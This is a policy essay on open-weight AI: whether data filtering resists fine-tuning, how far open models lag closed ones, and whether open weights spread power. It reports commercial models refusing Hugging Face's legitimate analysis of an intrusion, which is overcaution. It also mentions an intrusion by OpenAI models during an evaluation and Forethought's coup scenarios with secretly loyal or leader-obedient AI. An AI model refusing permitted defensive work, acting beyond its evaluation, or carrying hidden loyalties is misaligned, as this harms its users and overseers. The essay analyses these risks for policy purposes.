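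The experiment has important limits. O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions on harmless topics related to biological weapons. Their models were less capable than other open models of the same size, so the results may not carry over to a leading model. None of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it a text containing the answer. They suspected that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as using toxic language or trying to comply with harmful requests.

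Ten thousand steps is also inexpensive. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that someone who already had suitable text could reverse the filtering in the *Deep Ignorance* models for less than $100 in computing. Finding that text may be harder. O'Brien and colleagues noted that the biology papers they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and that genuinely dangerous material could be harder to collect.

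For specialized biology models, the data may be much easier to find. Maiwald and colleagues, who included staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, trained protein models without viral proteins. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and had little effect on other proteins. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences, which are in a public database, restored the lost performance for about $80 or less, even in the largest model. The filter also worked unevenly. The largest model got worse at predicting the effects of mutations mainly for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and hardly at all for the influenza family.

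Other researchers have tried to make filtering more precise or harder to reverse. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which preserved more of the knowledge they wanted to keep. They found that the method worked better on larger models, but advised against relying on it alone. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeatedly trained a model to get worse at medical text while it learned from everything else. An attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone.

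Glarou and Jaggi's result comes from a one-billion-parameter model, with medical text as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. If the same factor applied to the *Deep Ignorance* models, an attack that cost under $100 would cost up to about $2,000. This might deter someone with little money or no suitable data, but not the well-funded attacker in OpenAI's gpt-oss study. Guerra thought it unclear whether anyone would ever achieve full tamper resistance. For now, a developer should assume that a determined group can recover any knowledge for which it has good training data.

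### Attack and defence

The danger of a release also depends on what defenders can do with the model. In the statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei argued that biology may favour attackers because they can move faster than defenders. He thought an attacker might need only a capable model and widely available materials, and cited Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines, as an example of how long even a good defence takes. Defenders can use AI to design a vaccine, but they still have to test, manufacture and distribute it, and having the weights of a better model does little to speed up those stages.

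This is a strong argument about responding to an outbreak, but it assumes a model much more helpful than those in the laboratory trial appear to have been. It also leaves out defences that work before an outbreak. RAND recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, monitoring for early signs of misuse, controlling access to dangerous information and preparing to respond. Screening would help less if an attacker really needed only common materials. Amodei wanted testing before release to settle whether attackers would benefit more. Such tests could measure how much a model helps an attacker, but not how quickly a country can vaccinate its population.

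Hugging Face's use of the open model GLM-5.2 after the intrusion that month supports the opposite view for computer security. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), commercial models blocked the company's requests to analyse more than 17,000 records of the intruder's actions because the requests included real attack commands. The company did not name the models, but CBS News reported that they included Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Using GLM-5.2, Hugging Face finished the analysis in hours and said it would usually take days.

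By running the model on its own machines, Hugging Face also kept stolen passwords and other attack data inside the company. A less restricted closed model would not usually offer this advantage. Hugging Face advised other organizations to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

The case shows that safeguards can obstruct legitimate defenders and that an open model can solve that problem. It doesn't show that open weights help defenders more than attackers, because attackers can download GLM-5.2 too. It also isn't evidence of what criminals can do with open models, because the intrusion came from OpenAI's own models during an evaluation (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

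Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, said that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open source is the fastest way to provide them (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). David Sacks argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without difficulty. As with Kimi K3, his argument holds only for tasks that available Chinese models can already do about as well as the restricted American ones.

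Some evidence beyond this one incident suggests that open models are useful to defenders. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) compared models on several stages of cyberdefence work, including writing rules to detect attacks. The best open and closed models scored within 0.04 of each other on every measure, on a scale from 0 to 1. But a test of defensive skill doesn't measure how much the same models would help attackers.

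Amodei's argument and Hugging Face's experience are compatible because one concerns biology and the other cybersecurity. Hugging Face could fix the flaws that let the intruder in, but nobody can quickly protect a population against a new virus. However, a developer publishes the same weights for every field, so a model released to help network defenders also contains whatever it learned about viruses. Filtering could be most valuable here, since it might let a developer publish a model that is strong at cyberdefence but has much less dangerous biological knowledge. Legitimate biologists would then have to restore the missing knowledge or use another model.

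## The capability gap between open and closed models

The danger an open-weight release adds depends partly on how soon another developer would have published an equally capable model. Estimates of how far open models lagged behind closed ones between 2024 and late 2026 range from about three months to a year and a half. Some of this variation reflects real changes in the gap, but much of it comes from how researchers measured it.

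### Three ways to measure a lag

The simplest way to measure the gap is to count the months between when a closed model first reached a certain score on one benchmark and when an open model first did. But a single benchmark covers few skills, and it stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a non-profit research organization, therefore combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which the original GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5 scores 150.

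Researchers can also measure the gap by the computing power used in training. By Epoch's estimates, Meta used more to train Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, than OpenAI had used for GPT-4, released 16 months earlier. Training the leading Chinese open models takes much less. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro, released in April 2026, with less than half of GPT-4's computing power, so by this measure it was more than three years behind closed models. But Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with only about a quarter of GPT-4's computing power, and it scores 148 on the ECI, far above GPT-4.

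Training compute has become a poor guide to how far open models have caught up with closed ones. This matters for regulation because the EU's threshold for systemic risk is based on training compute, and Epoch's estimate for V4 Pro, 9.7 × 10^24 operations, is just below it.

### Why Epoch's figures fell from a year to three months

In November 2024, TIME reported Epoch AI's finding that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. A year later, Epoch estimated that the lag had averaged 3.5 months between January 2023 and October 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

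The second estimate covers the period in which Epoch had found a lag of about a year, so faster progress after 2024 can't fully explain the drop. Epoch had also counted an open model as caught up if its score was not significantly lower, so DeepSeek-V2, with a score of 125 to GPT-4's 126, counted as matching it after about 14 months.

The choice of closed model made a bigger difference. Epoch later rated Llama 3.1 405B as equal to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released a month before. Llama was therefore 16 months behind when compared with GPT-4 and one month behind when compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both figures are correct, because GPT-4 had stayed near the top for over a year and Meta then caught up with it and its successors at almost the same time. Epoch averaged the lag across levels of capability, so the long wait to match GPT-4 counted only for the levels where it occurred.

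Even if open models trail closed ones by three months on average, they can take more than a year to match an unusually large advance, the kind that most worries supporters of restriction.

### The four-month estimate

In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that open models had been an average of four months behind closed models since January. For each day, they took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Their estimate rose to six months when they required the open model to have a strictly higher score.

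The measured gap can depend on whether an open model must match a closed model's score or only come within the margin of error. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 against GPT-5's 150.0, a difference well within the margin of error. Its successor, K2.6, scored 151.6 but came out more than eight months after GPT-5.

The method also starts counting late. Suppose one company releases a closed model in January, a competitor releases a much better one in May, and an open model matches the January model in September. A government would have had eight months to respond to the January model. Epoch's method gives a lag of only four months because it starts counting in May, when the January model stopped being the best in the world.

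Epoch also expressed the average gap as 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released them eight and a half months apart, which is another reason to treat four months as a low estimate. Epoch described the gap as slightly larger than in its 2025 analysis, but this is weak evidence that it had widened, because the two methods differ and the earlier estimate was very uncertain.

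### Different tasks, different lags

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published its first public estimate of how far open models trail closed ones in hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

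The institute used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it, and V4 Pro did about as well as one released five months before it.

The second kind of test was a simulated attack on a whole network. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking even when it was new, so V4 Pro was further behind on this test than the headline range suggests. AISI considered the network tests weaker evidence because it had fewer of them and could not tell whether the models got stuck because they lacked hacking skill or because they were bad at long tasks.

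AISI warned that its results don't cover other capabilities, so readers can't assume that the gap for biological weapons is also four to seven months. AISI also said that the results don't predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that had brought some of the largest advances it had seen. Every estimate of the lag has this limitation, because researchers can measure how long a gap took to close only after it has closed.

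The US government's CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 on benchmarks covering several fields and found it about eight months behind the frontier. Using an index from the company Artificial Analysis, however, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model for hacking at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

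Most later results were towards the longer end. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 on a combined index of hacking tests, published on 16 October 2026. In September, Epoch had found a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that used photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture.

| Date | What researchers compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Overall performance, Epoch's report in TIME | About 12 months |
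| October 2025 | ECI scores since January 2023, Epoch AI | 3.5 months |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in several fields, CAISI | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | ECI scores since January 2026, Epoch AI | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb | 3.4 months |
| July 2026 | Two Chinese models on hacking tests, AISI | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Furniture assembly, Epoch AI | About 7 months |
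| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on hacking tests, Epoch AI | 6–7 months |

A developer can report no gap by choosing a favourable test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported Z.AI's own results for GLM-5.3. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known security flaws, beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But it trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real flaws into working attacks.

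### What the estimates leave out

Epoch thinks its figures may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores. A high score may reflect practice on similar questions more than general ability. Distillation could have a similar effect if a model learns to imitate a closed model's answers on common tasks but is weaker on unusual ones.

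Epoch also left out models without enough public results, and leading companies do not always release their best models. If a company uses a model internally for months before selling access to it, the gap between the best existing models and the best ones the public can download is longer than any of these estimates.

Open models may also be more useful to attackers than the lag suggests. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of them, so it probably underestimated their ability slightly. The open models were also much cheaper to run. V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task at its developer's advertised prices, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5, on short tasks that both models solved reliably. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make many more attempts with the open model.

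In his 2024 comment to NTIA, Withers expected price competition to favour closed models because their developers had begun to sell cheap, fast versions. He also thought open developers would struggle to pay for training and obtain good data, much of which was no longer public. He cited Mistral, which had kept the weights of Mistral Large private after publishing those of earlier flagships.

Withers was right that some companies would stop publishing their best models. He had given much weight to Meta's commitment to open releases, and in April 2026 Meta offered its Muse Spark model only through an API. But Chinese companies took over as the leading open developers, and the gap did not widen as he had thought it might.

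### The policymaking runway

NTIA's consultation shows how little time governments may have to act before open models catch up (the "policymaking runway"). President Biden ordered the report on 30 October 2023, and NTIA published it nine months later, on 30 July 2024.

If a closed model had first shown a dangerous ability on the day Biden signed the order, an open model four months behind would have had the same ability by the end of February 2024, the week NTIA began asking for comments. With CAISI's eight-month lag, an open model would have had it a month before NTIA's report came out. Only a lag of about a year would have left time to act after the report, which was advisory. California's legislature took almost seven months to pass SB 1047, which the governor then vetoed.

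A government that has already decided what to do should need less than nine months to respond. NTIA had to work out whether the United States needed a policy at all. If thresholds were set in advance, as NTIA recommended, officials would only have to run the tests and apply the rules. Testing can be quick. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the model, and the British and American institutes had completed preliminary tests by then. Having little time to respond is therefore a strong argument for preparing rules early, whether they are strict or permissive.

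The time this gap provides may also extend past the release of an equally capable open model. Many users of the strongest open models will need to rent computers until similarly capable models can run on consumer hardware, and the companies that rent them out have some chance of noticing misuse. Epoch found in August 2025 that models able to run on consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year or less.

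AISI described the gap as a period in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare before attackers have similar models without safeguards. But a software company that fixes a flaw during that period can still expose its users if it publishes the fix before it delivers the update. Epoch reported in October 2026 that its researchers had used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. They did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

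### Opposite conclusions from the same number

People who believe the gap is short can argue that governments must act early, because they will have no time once a dangerous ability appears. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimated in 2025 that DeepSeek was about six months behind, and called for government testing and stricter chip controls. Amodei, who thought distillation could bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones, wanted similar measures. Neither asked for a ban on open weights. AISI advised strengthening cyber defences.

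Some concluded that restriction is futile. EleutherAI reached this conclusion about GPT-3, and David Sacks reached it about tasks that Chinese models already handled well. But if an equally capable open model is four months away, withholding a model still delays attackers by up to four months.

A company that withholds every new model keeps attackers about four months behind the frontier, but the delay does not grow with each model withheld, and attackers still reach each new level of ability eventually. The value of this delay depends on what defenders can do in that time, which is usually more in cybersecurity than in biology.

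Even people who agree that open models are close to the frontier disagree about who benefits. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Clem Delangue of Hugging Face as saying that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of publishing dangerous capabilities, called this overstated, arguing that a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

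A long gap can also support either policy. NTIA's plan to leave open models alone while testing closed ones makes sense only if the tests give warning before an equally capable open model is released. But the Center for AI Policy, which in 2024 estimated the gap at about a year and a half, wanted the government to keep high-risk weights private. A long gap makes that policy more valuable, because withholding a model delays attackers for longer.

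Withers combined the two lines of thought when he proposed encouraging American companies to release models about as capable as Chinese ones, but not frontier models. Under his proposal, American companies could release more powerful models as Chinese models improved, even if defences had not.

The claim that open models protect the public against powerful AI companies is weaker when the gap is long, since a model a year behind may be little help against people who control the best ones. A shorter gap makes open models better competitors but also gives more people access to dangerous abilities sooner.

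## Whether open weights spread power

EleutherAI, Jeremy Howard and Mark Zuckerberg all defended open weights as a way to stop a few companies from controlling AI. That defence can mean three things, and evidence for one often does little to support the others. For example, a startup that switches to a cheaper open model gains a choice of suppliers, but its switch does nothing to prevent a coup.

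| Claim about open weights | Evidence that would help to test it |
|---|---|
| They increase competition among companies that build on models | Who uses open models, what closed developers charge, and how easily customers switch |
| They weaken the lead of frontier developers | Who trains the best models, on whose chips, and who earns the revenue |
| They guard against a seizure of political power | Whether people outside a leading AI project could detect or resist an attempt using models they can download |

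### Competition among companies that build on models

Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path* cites Mozilla's *State of Open Source AI*, which reports that 79% of developers build with open models, and that these models account for about a third of the work but only 4% of the revenue. Mozilla campaigns for openness, and developers who build with open models may still use closed ones for harder tasks. Even so, the figures suggest that most developers have a real alternative to the closed providers.

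Open models can also help customers who never use them, by limiting what closed developers can charge. In *Open weights are quietly closing up*, Alderson warns that without this limit a few companies could raise prices towards what AI is worth to their customers. He says it is worth at least ten times what he pays for it.

Suppose a closed model's work on some task is worth $10 to a company, while an open model's work is worth $8 and costs $1 to run. (The figures are invented.) The company gains $7 by using the open model, so it will pay at most $3 for the closed one. Without the open model, the price could rise to almost $10, unless closed developers undercut one another. If the open model's work were worth only $2, the closed developer could charge up to $9. Open weights therefore protect customers much better when the capability gap between open and closed models is small.

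Open weights also give customers some independence. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* calls them the only way an AI can truly belong to its user instead of being lent out on a company's terms. Konwinski thought Anthropic's short-lived policy of silently degrading some answers showed how a company that controls access can start to see itself as governing the technology. He did not accuse the companies' leaders of bad faith, but wrote that "good intentions are not a governance system".

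### The lead of frontier developers

Widder, Whittaker and West, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, the Signal Foundation and the AI Now Institute, gave the best-known argument that openness does little to weaken the largest companies in *Open (For Business)* (2023). They accepted that the most open AI systems let outsiders examine, reuse and extend them. But training a large model from scratch takes computing power, data and money that few organizations have, and running one for many users is also expensive. Even non-commercial projects that publish everything usually rent their computers from large technology companies. People who adapt a finished model also have no say in the important choices its developer made during training.

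Widder and colleagues concluded that openness is necessary but not sufficient for a level playing field. They also thought it could strengthen a large company that publishes a system others adopt, because the company can set the standards for everyone who builds on the system and benefit from their unpaid improvements. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that Meta's models had to stay open to become the industry standard, which fits this description.

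Some of the loudest calls to exempt open-source AI from regulation came from the companies that open AI was supposed to threaten, which prompted the paper. Those calls are a good reason to be suspicious, but they don't prove that openness helps those companies as a group. Meta earned its money from advertising, so free models could hurt rivals that sold access to AI much more than they hurt Meta.

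Other supporters of openness made more modest claims. In *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*, Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024) told NTIA that open models could "counter or at least offset" the trend towards a few dominant closed systems. They also wanted the same transparency and accountability rules for open and closed foundation models.

Since 2023, more developers have come close to the frontier than *Open (For Business)* might have led readers to expect. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI all trained models that trailed the best closed ones by months. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) cites estimates that help explain this. The cost of developing a frontier model rises about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power needed for any fixed level of performance falls about threefold. If computing prices stay the same, a model that costs $100 million today would cost about $11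 million to match in two years, but a new frontier model would cost $625 million. Followers can therefore keep matching earlier frontier models cheaply, while fewer and fewer companies can afford to develop the current ones.

It is also unclear how much open weights contributed to the Chinese companies' progress. The companies trained their own models and may also have distilled closed ones. Their need for American chips supports Widder and colleagues' argument, because an open licence can't make up for a lack of computing power.

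The revenue figures also support Widder and colleagues. If open models bring in only 4% of revenue, closed developers have far more income to spend on their next models. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* adds that large technology companies protect their position by tying customers to their existing products and by influencing politics. A company can download an open model and still rent everything needed to run it from one of those firms.

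NTIA predicted in 2024 that open weights would increase competition among products but have little effect on the market for the most advanced models. Evidence since then supports the prediction about products. The frontier market is more competitive than NTIA expected, but open weights may not be the main reason.

### Dependence on a few publishers

In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi points out that open-source software owes much of its success to contributed labour, and he thinks the debate about open models sometimes ignores money. Volunteers can write code in the evenings, but they can't donate a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars. The supply of strong open models therefore depends on a few companies, which can stop publishing whenever their plans change.

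Meta showed how quickly this can happen when it kept the weights of Muse Spark private. Companies that had built on Llama could keep using it, but an old model loses value as better ones appear, so nobody can rely on Llama alone to limit the power of closed developers.

Chinese companies are now the leading publishers of open-weight models, so users depend on different companies and a different government. That government's proposed export controls might cover some of the largest releases.

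Users also depend on the websites that distribute weights. CSET sees an advantage in this, because platforms such as Hugging Face make it easier to track who develops open models and how people alter them. These platforms also have some power over which models people find.

### Seizing political power

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a country, even an established democracy. The authors assume AI far more capable than today's, better than leading human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. They describe three dangers:

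- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials, who might refuse an illegal order, with AI systems that obey only them.
- Somebody could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that an army or government later uses.
- A few people could have exclusive access to abilities that would help them seize power.

Open weights are most relevant to the risk of exclusive access to AI. Forethought argues that if everyone had the same AI abilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over, because others could keep it in check. But it expects fewer people to have access, because fewer projects will be able to afford to develop frontier models, and executives or senior officials may demand unrestricted use of models that even their own employees cannot fully use.

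This is a strong reason to share access, but Forethought does not conclude that developers should make everything public. It accepts that doing so would reduce exclusive access the most, but considers some abilities too dangerous. Its advice depends on the ability:

| Ability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Military | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing development and use |
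| Hacking | People who secure critical systems first, others later |
| AI research | The company's employees and outside auditors |
| Strategy | The public, in most cases |

A company could follow this advice through APIs and secure facilities without publishing any weights. Forethought also wants strong security around versions of a model that have no safeguards. Publishing a powerful model's weights would let anyone remove its safeguards, but it would also end the leaders' monopoly on the model.

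Published models might also arrive too late. Companies use new models internally for months before releasing them. Forethought cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that better software alone would produce about three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. Epoch AI put the average lag for open models in early 2026 at four months too. In Davidson's scenario, an open model with that lag could be as far behind as GPT-2 was behind ChatGPT. The estimate is speculative, and if progress stayed steady, a model a few months old might still be useful for resisting an attempt. But open weights would offer the least protection if progress sped up this much, which is also when the leading project would be most dangerous.

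People with identical weights would still have unequal power if some had more computers. OpenAI's o1 model scored about 20% on a mathematics competition when it used little computing power to answer and about 80% when it used much more. A government could also run a million copies of a published model while a citizen could run only one. Forethought recognizes that sharing a model leaves this imbalance in place if only a few people control the computers.

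Weights could help outsiders search for secret loyalties. In an experiment that Forethought cites, a team that could only query a model failed to find the hidden objective its developers had given it. However, Forethought also wants auditors to examine the training data, and ideally the training code, which most developers of open-weight models keep private. Auditors would also need access to the systems a company uses internally, which publishing a different model would not provide.

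### Open weights in the hands of authoritarian governments

The most serious objection to the argument that open weights spread power is that repressive governments can download them too. CSET notes that a government short of advanced chips can adapt an open model with far less computing power than it would need to train one. Once the weights are released, the developer can't stop a secret police force from using the model, and the release could save a repressive government time and money.

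Another open American model would help some governments more than others. It would add less in China, which already trains strong models, than in a dictatorship with no AI industry, though that dictatorship can download Chinese models. CSET also thinks governments may consider open models too unreliable for military or intelligence work and prefer to work with a developer that controls the whole training process.

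A related problem could arise in a democracy. Forethought wants AI companies to include rules against helping with coups in their government contracts, because a president could not change those terms alone. But a president who could run a sufficiently powerful open model on government computers would not need a company's consent. The same independence that protects a hospital from its AI provider would remove one of the few outside checks on a government's use of AI. Citizens could use the same model to investigate or organize against the government, but the government would usually have more computers, as well as the police and the army.

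### Other checks on power

Publishing weights is only one way to limit a company's or government's control of AI, and some alternatives address a coup more directly. Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several independent projects, so that one compromised supplier could not control them all. It also advises against merging frontier development into a single national project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. Outsiders might lack the expertise to audit such a project, and the whole government would depend on its systems. The July 2026 industry letter on Microsoft's website raised the same concern about single points of failure, but as an argument for open weights.

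| Measure | Competition among product companies | Frontier developers' lead | Seizure of political power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | Helps a lot while open models stay near the frontier | Helps little without computing power | Reduces exclusive access, but also equips repressive governments |
| Shared access | Helps if many companies get it | Helps little | Reduces exclusive access while it lasts |
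| Independent audits | Little effect | Little effect | Could expose secret loyalties |
| Public computing | Helps small developers | Helps only with a very large budget | Lets more outsiders test powerful models |
| Antitrust enforcement | Could stop companies from tying customers to their products | Could block mergers or separate businesses | Could keep several projects in existence |

Some of these measures would make publishing weights more effective. Open Future's *AI and the Commons* (2024) agreed with Widder and colleagues that openness alone was no "magic bullet" and called for investment in public digital infrastructure. With access to public computing infrastructure, a university could do more with published weights than run a small model slowly. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* stressed that the companies that dominated online platforms were now at the centre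 of AI, and that governments therefore needed to consider market structure as well as the technology's risks. Forethought suggested encouraging separate companies to fine-tune models and sell access to them, and discouraging AI developers from designing their own chips.

Regulation can also increase concentration. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that American rules penalizing open-weight systems would favour closed ones and leave leadership in open models to other countries. This is a reason to design such rules carefully, but restricting only the most dangerous models would leave most competition among product companies intact.

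Publishing weights has the advantage of being harder to reverse than any of the alternatives. A chief executive can end an access programme, and a president can dismiss auditors or close a public computing centre. Forethought admits that a powerful leader might remove many of its proposed safeguards on the way to seizing power, but weights that thousands of people had already downloaded would remain available. This irreversibility makes a release very risky if the model can help someone build a weapon, but it also makes the release useful against a government that wants to monopolize AI.

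### Whether the industry dispute addresses corporate power

Some critics think both sides of the industry's argument leave the largest companies in charge. In *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, Scott (2026) compares the July letter on open weights with *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that appeared four days later. Employees of frontier AI companies organized the second letter with support from two non-profits, and it drew more than 1,300 signatures. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to slow frontier development, and warned that companies might be close to automating AI research.

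Scott argues that the two letters lead to a two-tier arrangement. Customizable open models would spread through the economy and public life, while the few companies building the most advanced systems would become indispensable to defining the dangers and writing the rules. Widder, Whittaker and West had likewise observed in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024) that powerful organizations were using claims about both the benefits and the dangers of openness to shape policy.

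Scott's criticism applies less well to the safety organizations than to the companies. The Future of Life Institute asked for stricter antitrust enforcement, and Asawa and Gonzalez proposed public-interest research institutions. Both measures would challenge corporate power without requiring anyone to publish the weights of a dangerous model.
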